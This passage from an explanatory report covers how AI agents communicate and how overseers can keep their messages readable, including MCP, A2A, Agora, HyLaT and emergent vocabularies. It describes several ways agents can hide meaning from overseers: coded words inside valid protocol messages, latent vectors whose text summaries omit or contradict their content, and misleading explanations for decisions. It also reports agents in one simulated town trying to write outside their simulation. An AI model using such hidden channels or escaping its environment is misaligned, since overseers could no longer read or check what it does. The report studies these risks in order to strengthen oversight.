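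A similar method might help with messages between agents, but these experiments covered only the reasoning of single models. A team would also need to make sure the agent that knows the goal passes it on.

### What readability has cost so far

The measured price depends on the method and the task, and also on what the developer would have done otherwise:

| Method | Task | Benefit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
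| KL penalty | Describing scenes | People chose correctly 69% of the time, up from 62% | The agent listener fell from 82% to 79% |
| More weight on human captions | Describing scenes | More ordinary wording, but no gain for human listeners | The agent listener fell from 94% to 90% |
| Choosing among captions, compared with invented symbols | Describing scenes | People chose correctly 86% of the time, up from 50% | The agent listener fell from 98% to 83% |
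| Language reward | Mathematics and coding | Reasoning stayed in one language | Little or none in mathematics, a slight loss in coding |
| LangGround | Pursuit and rescue | Messages matched recorded sentences fairly closely | No loss of speed in the agents' own teams |
| Reward Description Training | Word limits, comparisons and coding | The monitor caught 85% of misconduct, up from 18% | A second training run and more false alarms |

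The break-even formula for unfamiliar partners also works for human readers. In the scene game, choosing among captions was 15 percentage points less accurate than invented symbols with the agent listener, but 36 points more accurate with people. If every correct choice is equally valuable, choosing among captions is better once people make up more than 29% of the listeners. The threshold for the KL penalty is 30%. Adding weight to human captions has no threshold, because both kinds of listener did slightly worse with it.

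*Optima* still provides the most direct evidence for teams of language models. Keeping messages readable usually took extra tokens, but it led the agents to better answers.

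## What do shared protocols such as MCP and A2A settle?

A readability reward affects only the agents that a developer trains. When agents from different companies work together, no single developer sets all the rewards, so the companies need another way to agree on how their agents communicate. Two published protocols now provide part of that agreement. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects them to other agents. Both specify how a message travels and how its fields are arranged, but leave most of the wording and its meaning to developers and agents.

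### The four parts of a message

Suppose the invoice checker and the approver in the payments team now belong to different companies. Before the checker can warn the approver about a supplier's new bank account, the companies have to agree on the delivery, format, vocabulary and meaning of their messages.

Delivery covers the address, the type of connection and proof of the sender's identity. Format covers the fields in a message and the kind of data each one contains. Vocabulary covers the words or codes that can go in those fields, such as "hold" and "clear". Meaning covers what the words refer to and what should happen as a result. For example, a "hold" might last until an employee phones the supplier, or only until the next morning.

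### One exchange over MCP and A2A

The checker first looks up the supplier in its company's records, using MCP. It sends a web request with the protocol version, the method (`tools/call`), the name of a tool (say, `get_supplier`) and the supplier's number in the data format JSON. The Model Context Protocol documentation requires every tool to have an input schema, which lists the values the tool accepts and their types. If the tool's developer also provides an output schema, the server's structured results must match it.

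Developers name their own tools, so two servers can each offer a tool called "search" that does something different. Developers also explain what the values mean, but a schema can't enforce the explanation. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) includes a sample weather tool whose schema requires the temperature to be a number. The unit, Celsius, appears only in the description, so a server that returned the temperature in Fahrenheit would still pass the check.

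The checker then contacts the approver through A2A. It reads the approver's Agent Card, a file that lists an agent's skills, address and login requirements, and sends the invoice with a message. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* requires a message to have an ID, a role that identifies the sender, and one or more parts. Each part contains text, raw bytes, a web address or JSON data. Here, a text part reads "new account number, hold until confirmed".

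The approver can answer directly or open a task, which is a record of the work with its own ID and state. A2A defines nine states, including "working", "completed" and "input required". If the approver sets the state to "input required", the checker's software can recognise that the approver is waiting for more information, whoever built the approver. A2A provides a small shared vocabulary for the progress of work, but not for invoices or bank accounts.

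| Part of the message | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The protocol sets the rules | The protocol sets the rules and offers three standard types of connection |
| Format | The protocol sets the outer fields, and each tool's schema sets the rest | The protocol sets the outer fields, but any text or data can go inside |
| Vocabulary | The tool's developer chooses it | The protocol names the task states, and agents choose the rest |
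| Meaning | The tool's developer describes it | The protocol defines the task states, and agents settle the rest |

### A private language that follows every rule

If the checker writes "@K3" instead of the warning in English, the A2A message is still valid, because it has the same ID, role and number of parts, and "@K3" is still text. The agents could also send hidden states as raw bytes or as a list of numbers in JSON, so even latent communication can comply fully with the protocol.

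A company can block some of this. An Agent Card lists the types of content an agent accepts, and the agent can reject others, so an approver that accepts only plain text won't receive raw bytes. But it could still receive coded messages written in plain text, such as "@K3", or "the weather is fine" when that secretly means a check failed.

Some unreadable text also has a legitimate purpose. MCP's documentation advises servers to identify items such as shopping baskets with strings like "bsk_a1b2c3", because an identifier with a visible structure makes others easier to guess. This is sensible for security, but ordinary logs then contain many strings that nobody can interpret, and a code word could pass for one of them.

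Adopting a protocol doesn't change what the agents' training rewards, so any pressure to shorten messages continues inside an A2A text field.

Overseers can still use the outer fields to control which tools agents call. Since July 2026, MCP web requests have carried the method and tool name in their headers. A gateway, a program that a company's traffic passes through, can use these headers to decide whether to allow a request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A company could therefore stop the approver from calling a payment tool without understanding anything the agents write to each other.

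### The earlier attempt at a universal agent language

In the 1990s, researchers tried to standardise more of the message. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known results. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) had an extensible set of message types such as "ask" and "tell". Its successor, FIPA-ACL, was the Agent Communication Language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body. It drew on speech-act theory, the philosophical idea that people use words to do things, such as promise or give orders, as well as to describe the world.

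In FIPA-ACL, the checker would send "the account number has changed" as an "inform" message and "hold the payment" as a "request" message. The approver's software could use the message type to tell a report from a request before interpreting the content.

FIPA defined these message types by what agents believe and intend. An agent uses an "inform" message correctly only if it believes the statement, wants the receiver to believe it too, and doesn't think the receiver already has a view on the matter.

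In *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998), the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody can check from outside whether a message meets such a definition. If the checker informs the approver that the supplier has confirmed the account, an auditor can phone the supplier to find out whether that is true, but can't find out what the checker believed when it sent the message. The auditor therefore can't tell whether the checker used "inform" correctly. Singh noted that agents from different vendors, and even from different research projects, still couldn't communicate with each other. He proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. An auditor could, for example, use the bank's records to check whether a promise to pay by Friday was kept.

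Access to a model's internal states hasn't solved the problem, because English translations of those states are still unreliable. Companies are also unlikely to give one another that access.

Today's protocols mostly avoid definitions based on beliefs. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" as a guiding principle, meaning that agents can work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. But A2A avoids Singh's objection largely by defining so little. It defines what "completed" means for a task, but not what counts as a completed invoice check.

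Designers who need a word to have a firm meaning can define it by its visible consequences. Companies that pay suppliers could agree that a "hold" on an account means nobody may send money to it until a named employee releases the hold. An auditor could check compliance from the bank's records and the release form. The companies would need such definitions only for the few words where a misunderstanding is costly. Language models can usually interpret the rest in English, which agents in the 1990s couldn't do.

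### Why a common language doesn't make agents honest

Two agents can agree exactly on what a word means and still have a reason to mislead each other. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a sender can credibly tell a receiver when their interests differ.

Suppose a supplier's agent knows how many spare parts a buyer will need, and the buyer's agent decides how many to order. The need, in thousands of parts, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer wants to order exactly what it needs, but the supplier wants it to order *b* more. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the order and the one it wants, and both sides know all this.

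If *b* is 0.1 and the buyer believed every figure, the supplier would add 0.1 to each one. The buyer knows this, so it doesn't take exact figures at face value. Crawford and Sobel proved that the supplier can credibly say only which of several ranges the need falls into. In this example, the largest possible number of ranges is the largest whole number *N* for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

When *b* is 0.1, *N* is 2. The supplier says "low" if the need is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The buyer then orders the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. At a need of exactly 0.3, the supplier would like an order of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both possible orders. The supplier prefers the smaller order when the need is below 0.3 and the larger one when the need is above 0.3, so it has no reason to lie.

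When *b* is 0.01, up to seven ranges are possible. When *b* is 0.25 or more, there is only one, so the buyer learns nothing from the message. More words or a more precise data format wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the conflict of interest. If *b* is zero, as it may be for two agents with the same task reward, the supplier can report the exact need.

The result assumes that messages are free to send, that the buyer can't check them, and that the two sides deal with each other only once. Evidence, penalties for false statements and the prospect of future business can make precise messages credible. Protocols can support these measures. For example, version 1.0 of A2A added signatures that let a client verify an Agent Card. A signed statement can still be false, but the signature makes it easier to hold the right company responsible for a lie.

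### How do current protocols differ?

Sander and colleagues compared nine open-source protocols on five dimensions. These are their classifications for MCP, A2A and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which aims to connect agents directly across the internet:

| Dimension | MCP | A2A | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent communicates with | Tools and data | Other agents | Other agents |
| What a message carries | Structured data and files | Text, structured data or both | Text, structured data or both |
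| Whether the protocol keeps track of a conversation | No | Yes | Yes |
| How an agent finds a partner | It must already know the address | It can use a central registry | It can use a central registry |
| Who sets the message structure | Developers, in advance | Developers, in advance | Agents can negotiate it as they work |

Of the nine protocols, all seven that connect agents to each other keep track of conversations and accept both text and structured data. Five of the nine let developers define several message structures in advance, and two, ANP and Agora, let agents negotiate new ones.

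None of the five dimensions covers whether people can read the content or whether agents agree on its meaning. Sander and colleagues also found that privacy safeguards, compliance checks and ways to enforce policies were largely missing from all nine protocols. They expect developers to combine several protocols in layers, with rigid ones for calling tools and more flexible ones for long discussions.

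IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, one of the nine they sampled in July 2025, merged into A2A the following month. They classify MCP as keeping no record of a conversation, but according to the release post, it relied on sessions until July 2026. Each request now carries everything the server needs.

### Who runs the standards, and who uses them?

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, now hosts both MCP and A2A. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) announced A2A's move to the new foundation on 17 August 2026. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the foundation had fewer than 40 members when it started in December 2025, and its main backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Linux Foundation's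 *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) put the membership at 247 organisations on 13 August 2026.

In July 2026, MCP's maintainers reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. This suggests heavy use, but it doesn't measure the number of users, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

For A2A, the foundation reports support from more than 150 organisations and names some working systems. Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, its operating system's assistant, with agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone makers' assistants through A2A, so people can ask an assistant to send a message or start a call. Google, Microsoft and Amazon support A2A in their cloud services. These examples show that companies use A2A for real work, but not how much of the traffic between agents it carries.

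Governments have so far mostly encouraged standards rather than written them. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes a programme that began in February at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The programme promotes industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, supports open-source protocols, and funds or conducts research on agent security and identity. NIST justifies it by warning that without reliable agents that can work together, the market may fragment and adoption may suffer.

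### Does anyone have to keep or read the messages?

Neither MCP nor A2A requires agents to write in a language that people can read, and their rules on keeping records are weak. MCP's documentation says that the software making a call "should" log its use of tools for audits. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement.

Under the A2A specification, the agent that does the work decides which messages to keep in a task's history. The approver could therefore ignore the checker's warning and leave it out of the record. The checker's company can keep its own copy, but the two companies would then have different records of the same conversation. The specification warns developers not to rely on messages to deliver critical information. Companies that need a complete history have to agree separately on how to keep one.

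The law can require more than the protocols do. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be able to record events automatically. The logs must help people trace how a system worked, but the Act doesn't prescribe a language for messages between agents. The logging rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. The Act also requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and a regulator might argue that a private language prevents this. Paying invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the payments team would probably be exempt.

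### What does uniformity save, and what does it cost?

Shared protocols save the most work on connections between companies. In an invented example, 20 companies all want their agents to work together, which makes 190 pairs. A custom connection takes each pair 10 days of work, with six for delivery and format and four to agree on words and their meanings. Connecting every pair this way would take 1,900 days. With a shared protocol, each company does the six days of work once, but each pair still has to agree on words, so the total falls to 880 days, of which 760 are spent on vocabulary and meaning. If all 20 companies also adopted one vocabulary, each would do all 10 days of work once, and the total would fall to 200.

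Agents also lose little precision by sharing a common way to deliver and format messages. Sales staff and engineers may need different words, but they can usually format and send their messages the same way. The economic case for specialised codes therefore applies mainly to the content of messages, which MCP and A2A leave open.

Another drawback of uniformity is that a standard with many users is hard to change without breaking their software. So far, MCP and A2A have changed quickly and their users have had to keep up. Ghumare (2026) warns in *A2A v1.0* that almost everything in the 2025 guides to A2A, including his own, is now wrong in its details. Agents treat a client that doesn't state its version as using the old version 0.3, so an agent that supports only version 1.0 will reject it. MCP's July 2026 release also broke existing software, and its maintainers now promise at least twelve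 months' notice before they remove a feature. That gives users time to adapt, but it also keeps poor features in use for longer.

Shared protocols can also spread security flaws. The same MCP release fixed one that let a client confuse one login server with another. When thousands of developers follow the same rules, they can all inherit the same flaw, although one correction to the rules then helps all of them. With separate custom connections, an attacker would have to find a different flaw in each, but fewer people would be looking for flaws to fix.

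Early vendors also have a lasting influence on a protocol and can skew it towards their own needs. A2A's founding organisations were Amazon's cloud division, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow, all of which sell technology to businesses. Opaque execution suits companies that want to protect how their products work. If customers or regulators had written the first version, they might have asked for more information about an agent's plans.

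Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025) go further in *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols*, describing MCP as an example of large technology providers seeking influence and control. One of them belongs to the community behind ANP, a rival protocol that they present as the open and decentralised alternative. The Agentic AI Foundation replies to such concerns that A2A's partners include direct competitors, who would stay together only if none of them controlled the protocol. Neutral ownership makes it harder for one company to change the rules for its own benefit, but it doesn't undo the founders' choices.

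For delivery and format, the gains from a shared protocol seem clearly larger than these drawbacks, as long as the maintainers can correct flaws quickly. This is less certain for vocabulary, because specialised teams would lose precision.

### Why do developers adopt or extend a standard?

A developer gains from adopting a protocol when

number of partners that use it × work saved per partner > work needed to adopt it

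In the example with 20 companies, adoption takes six days and saves six days per partner, so a company saves time overall once it has at least two partners. Each company that joins gives the others another possible partner, so a protocol with an early lead can attract most of the market even if a rival is better designed.

A company may adopt a shared protocol just because one powerful partner uses it. Huawei chose A2A for Celia, so app developers who want Celia to use their apps' agents have to support it. Companies may also want a say in the rules. In Google's announcement that it was donating A2A, Salesforce said it was helping to set the standards and thereby extending its own platform for agents.

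Developers extend a protocol when it lacks something they need. Google Cloud and PayPal, for example, are using the Agent Payments Protocol to add payment authorisation to shopping agents that communicate over A2A. Amazon's cloud division contributed an MCP extension for long-running tasks, which its own customers can use. MCP extensions have their own maintainers and version numbers, and the two sides of a connection negotiate which ones to use (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A group of hospitals or banks could therefore revise its vocabulary without waiting for every other user of the protocol.

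Extensions can also divide a common standard. An A2A agent can require clients to understand and follow an extension. A dominant company could require one that only its own products handle well and still comply with A2A. Customers could use the same mechanism to require readable messages, such as an English explanation with every payment instruction. Developers have little reason to offer such explanations on their own, because the protocol already lets their agents connect without them.

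## Can one system combine specialised languages with a common one?

Agents in one system can use English for unusual messages and a compact format for routine ones, or they can reason in a form people can't read and state their conclusions in English. Researchers have built both kinds of system, and the two kinds give a human reader very different amounts of information.

### Why no single format does everything

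Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, argue that large networks of agents need communication that is versatile (agents can exchange many kinds of message), efficient (running the agents and sending messages takes few resources) and portable (many agents can adopt it with little programming). They call the conflict between these aims the Agent Communication Trilemma, and claim that no single format achieves all three.

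A standard interface for banking data is easy to adopt because it uses a fixed set of familiar concepts, but agents can't use it to communicate about anything else. RDF, a format that describes how things are related, can express almost anything, but a programmer has to program each agent with the concepts its network uses. English is versatile and language models can already use it, but it's ambiguous, and running a large model costs far more than running an ordinary program.

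This argument rests on examples rather than a proof, and the examples aren't entirely consistent. RDF appears first as a versatile format that takes work to adopt, and later as the portable option. The claim also weakens as models get cheaper, because English then comes closer to having all three properties. Still, Sander and colleagues also think no single protocol is likely to maximise all three.

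Readability to people isn't one of the three properties, so a format could resolve the trilemma and still leave overseers with nothing to read.

### How Agora works

Marro and colleagues designed Agora, a protocol that lets agents negotiate their own message structures. The format depends on how frequent a message is. For the most frequent messages, agents use existing standards and code that people have written. For less frequent ones, they exchange structured data and can write their own routines, which are small programs that handle a message without calling a language model. They use English for rare messages and when a routine fails.

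In a demonstration with two agents, one managed bookings for guided tours in London and warned customers about heavy rain. The other supplied weather forecasts. They developed a format in five steps:

1. The booking agent asked for a forecast in English, and the weather agent replied in English.
2. As the cost of these exchanges grew, the booking agent checked whether the weather agent already supported a suitable format. It didn't, so the two negotiated one.
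3. They recorded the result in a protocol document, which describes the format in plain text. A request contains a place and a date. A reply contains the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four words: "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy".
4. Each agent wrote a routine for its own side of the exchange.
5. From then on, the booking agent included the document's hash in each request, so that the weather agent knew which routine to run.

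A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a different hash, so agents can use the hash to identify a protocol document without a central body assigning numbers. Each request also lists places where the receiver can download the document. A new agent downloads it, computes its hash and checks that it matches the one in the request. The agent can then use its language model to follow the document, or write a routine to do so, even if it has never communicated with the agents that negotiated the format.

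The result is a publicly documented specialised language. Its small vocabulary makes it imprecise in places. On a foggy day, for example, the weather agent has to pick one of the four words or go back to English. The hash proves that both agents have the same document, but not that their routines follow it correctly, so it would not detect a routine that wrongly reported rainfall in inches.

An overseer also needs the documents to interpret the log. Agora leaves it to the agents to store these documents, so a company that wants to read old messages should keep its own copy of every document its agents have used.

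### When does a routine pay for itself?

Suppose a model call costs 1 cent, writing a routine costs 5 cents and running it costs almost nothing. The routine pays for itself after five messages. In general,

break-even number of messages = cost of writing the routine / (cost of a model call − cost of running the routine)

If the routine fails on a fifth of messages and the agents have to handle those in English, it saves an average of 0.8 cents per message and takes seven messages to recover its cost. Having an engineer spend $2 worth of time checking the routine raises the break-even number much more, to 205 messages. A busy service can therefore afford to check every routine, but for less common requests, checking could cost more than the routines save.

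The best method can also differ between the two sides of an exchange. If 100 customers each ask a weather service one question, the service should write a routine to answer them, but the customers should let their models write the requests. Agora allows this because both sides only have to follow the same document.

In the weather demonstration, negotiating the format and writing both routines cost 4.3 cents, while an exchange in English cost 2 cents on average. The agents therefore saved money from the third use onward.

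Marro and colleagues also tested a network of 100 agents running three different language models. Eighty-five assistants, some far more active than others, sent requests to 15 agents that offered services such as hotel bookings, taxis and food delivery. The agents could share protocol documents through three databases. Handling 1,000 requests cost $36.23 when the agents used only English and $7.67 with Agora. The difference grew during the run as the agents wrote more routines and called their models less often.

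Unlike most savings from compact languages, this one would be hard to match with shorter English, because a routine avoids the model call altogether. But the test favoured routines. With 15 services and 1,000 requests, each service handled an average of at least 67, and a more varied workload would offer fewer chances to reuse a format. The figures also cover only the agents' spending, so they don't show whether the answers were right.

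The network developed chains of exchanges that no single agent knew in full, because each agent knew only its immediate partners. To fill a food order, a restaurant's agent contacted a delivery service's agent, which then checked the traffic with a third agent. A person could read every protocol document and still have to piece together several conversations to find out why a meal arrived late.

### HyLaT sends reasoning as numbers and answers as text

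Agora chooses a format for each message according to how common the message is. *HyLaT* instead splits every message into two parts. The first is six hidden states, or latent vectors, that carry explanations and reasoning, and the second is a short text with the answer or commitment.

Training has two stages. In the first, a single model learns from questions that come with written reasoning and a short answer. It processes each question twice, once writing out the reasoning and the answer, and once producing six vectors and then the answer. Nobody can supply the "correct" vectors for it to copy. Instead, training compares the model's internal states just before the answer, such as at the word "is" in "My answer is A", and pushes the state that follows the vectors towards the one that follows the written reasoning. The model minimises

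α × error in the answer after the vectors + β × error in the written reasoning and answer + γ × difference between the internal states

where α, β and γ are weights that the researchers choose.

In the second stage, agents learn from group conversations to interpret each other's vectors. Some of these conversations are debates, and in others each agent answers part of a larger question. Average accuracy fell from 57.8% with both stages to 43.6% without the second and 38.4% without the first. Without the second stage, 22% of responses also broke the required format.

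In the debates that the researchers used to compare English and latent teams, five of the eight question sets came from the same sources as the training data, and three were new:

| Team | Accuracy on familiar sets | Accuracy on new sets | Tokens per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, trained | 69.1% | 40.6% | 505 | 5.5 s |
| Latent, trained | 66.9% | 38.3% | 57 | 0.7 s |
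| HyLaT | 69.5% | 38.3% | 72 | 1.5 s |

On familiar question sets, HyLaT was as accurate as a team trained to communicate in English and used a seventh of the tokens. On new sets, it was about two points less accurate than the English team and no better than the latent team. Most of its advantage over the latent team came from one set of common-sense questions. It's unclear whether larger models would gain as much from the added text.

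### What would a person reading only HyLaT's text miss?

An overseer reading the text can see what each agent concluded and whether it changed its mind, but almost none of the reasoning. Three agents that each send a message in both rounds produce six messages and 36 vectors per question. If the count of 72 tokens includes the vectors, each message has about six tokens of text, roughly the length of "My answer is A".

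If the invoice checker in the payments team writes "hold" in the first round and "pay" in the second, the text doesn't show why it changed its answer. It may have found proof that the supplier really changed banks, or another agent may have persuaded it with a bad argument.

The text could also be misleading. Training rewards the text for stating the right answer, not for summarising the vectors accurately. The receiver gets both parts, so it may act on something in the vectors that the text leaves out or contradicts. A researcher could check for this with the message-swapping test by replacing only the vectors. If the receiver's decision often changes, the text isn't an adequate record of what the agents told each other.

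HyLaT's first stage keeps the model's ability to write out its reasoning, so an overseer could ask an agent to explain its answer in words. But the agent would be reasoning again from the start, so its explanation might not match the vectors it had sent. Translating the vectors directly would be no safer, because current translations of internal states often add or omit details.

### Tracing new words to measurements

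Some machine vocabularies are easier to interpret because their words stand for things people can measure. Researchers in Brussels and Namur let agents develop such vocabularies from data, according to *没有人类教授语言，没有预设交流规则，AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系* (张, 2026) in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The study appeared in a computational linguistics journal in October 2026.

The agents started without any words or communication rules. They interacted in pairs, inventing words and adjusting the concepts behind them according to whether each exchange succeeded. Over many exchanges, the whole population came to share a vocabulary. The method worked on 37 datasets, including the chemical properties of wines, NASA's data on planets outside the solar system, and images of birds and faces.

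Each word is linked to a prototype, a typical example of the concept, which people can relate to the sensor data. In a hypothetical case, the prototype for one word might be a wine with 14% alcohol and low acidity. A person could then work out roughly what the word means without asking the agents. If the system also saved its sensor readings, the person could check whether an agent had used the word for a wine that fits the prototype.

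Two machines with the same kind of sensor may get different readings. In earlier work, Verheyen, Beuls and Van Eecke presented six experiments on such problems. They found that the method coped with faulty sensors, uncalibrated sensors and noisy observations, and that agents could keep learning as conditions changed.

The approach is promising for robots, vehicles and industrial sensors, which often have to describe things English has no short words for. It would help less with a message such as "the supplier seems unreliable", since no sensor measures reliability. It may also be harder to apply to pictures than to wine. If a prototype for faces consists of numbers that a neural network extracted, an overseer who traces a word back to it finds only more numbers to interpret.

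### Where should a common language be required?

In each of these designs, people can read some of what the agents exchange. A company could choose that part deliberately by requiring a common, human-readable language at particular points and letting agents communicate as they like elsewhere:

| Where it is required | What it preserves | Main cost | How it can fail | Tested so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
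| Between teams | Cooperation, and a record of what teams tell each other | Some agents have to know two languages | Problems within a team stay hidden | Agora measured costs, but not oversight |
| At decisions with outside effects | A chance to stop a harmful action | An explanation for each decision | The explanation omits the real reason | HyLaT puts answers in text, but only in question-answering tests |
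| In logs | The ability to investigate afterwards | A summary of each exchange | The summary omits what the agents used | Untested for private languages |
| In a published dictionary | Short messages that outsiders can look up | Keeping definitions up to date | A word's meaning changes | Tested with agents as readers, but not with overseers |

In the economic example of two teams, each team's own binary code averaged 1.5 digits per message and the best common code averaged 1.8. If one message in ten goes to the other team and only those messages use the common code, the average is 1.53 digits, so the teams keep most of the benefit of specialising. Agents that write to both teams have to learn two codes, unless the company uses a translator.

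The overseer sees only the messages that cross the boundary between teams, so where a company draws that boundary affects oversight. If the invoice checker and the approver belong to the same team, the warning about the new bank account never has to appear in readable form. Putting them in different teams makes the warning readable but also makes their routine messages longer.

A system can require a common language only for decisions with outside effects. For example, agents could discuss an invoice however they like but have to explain in English why they want to pay it. Suppose they exchange 100 messages and make two payments. English messages of 50 tokens each would take 5,000 tokens. Coded messages of 10 tokens each, plus two English explanations of 100 tokens each, would take 1,200.

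The weakness is that the agents may make their decision for one reason and write down another. In a stricter version, only a separate agent could make payments, and it would see only the explanation and the company's records. The other agents would have to put enough evidence in the explanation to justify the payment. They could still lie, but the paying agent could check their claims against the records. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement with agents that use a private language.

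The company also has to decide which actions count. An agent that changes a supplier's details in a shared database hasn't paid anyone, but the change may determine where next month's payment goes.

Summaries for the log interfere least with the agents' work, because another program can write them afterwards. They are also the easiest to get wrong without anyone noticing. An unclear message between agents may cause the receiver to fail at its task, which gives somebody a reason to fix it. But the agents can keep working as before when a summary is wrong, so people may discover the error only during an investigation.

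For example, the checker's latent message might contain the new account number and a strong doubt about it, while the summary reads "invoice checked, account details updated". The company could look for such omissions by giving a copy of the approver the summary instead of the original message. If the approver makes the same decision 95% of the time when it gets the original message twice, but only 80% of the time when it gets the summary instead, the summary has probably left out something that mattered. A high match rate would be less conclusive, because a summary can lead to the same decision for a different reason. The company should therefore keep the original messages too, although they take up far more storage.

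Readers may need a glossary even for logs written in English. Baronchelli notes that agents in Emergence World soon used their jargon without explaining it, and that some expressions became templates for new ones. An investigator who starts reading in the second week will have missed the messages that made the jargon's meaning clear.

Agents can keep their short words everywhere if they publish a dictionary of what each one means. In the experiments with invented words for flags, different models understood each other much better once they had the sender's dictionary. *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that agents can connect such words to human language. Its agents agreed on new words for unfamiliar images, and these words were related in meaning to existing ones.

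The dictionary may not need to be long. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli, 2026) tracked names that agents coined in more than 2.5 million messages across simulated towns, simple grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few became shared. A company could save work by defining only the common ones, though an investigator may need a rare word that two agents used just before something went wrong. Separate populations also settled on different conventions, so each team may need its own dictionary.

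Agents can also work together successfully without meaning the same thing by a word. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) points out that most studies of communication between agents don't check whether agents that coordinate also interpret messages the same way. Suppose one agent uses "large order" for more than 100 items and another for more than €5,000. If every item costs €50, they always agree. When the company starts buying cheaper items, they disagree about an order for 200 items at €10 each. A dictionary entry that reads "an unusually big purchase" won't show which agent is right, so definitions in terms of quantities or visible consequences are safer.

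Meanings can also change after publication. Agora's hashes could help if every message included the hash of the dictionary current when the agent wrote it. An investigator would then know which definition applied, though not whether the agent had followed it.

A dictionary may be hardest to keep current when it is most needed. In one of the towns that Baronchelli studied, a burst of new names appeared after the agents tried to write outside their simulation. One town can't establish a pattern, but agents probably need new words when they attempt something new. A sudden rise in undefined words could therefore warn an overseer even before anyone knows what the words mean.
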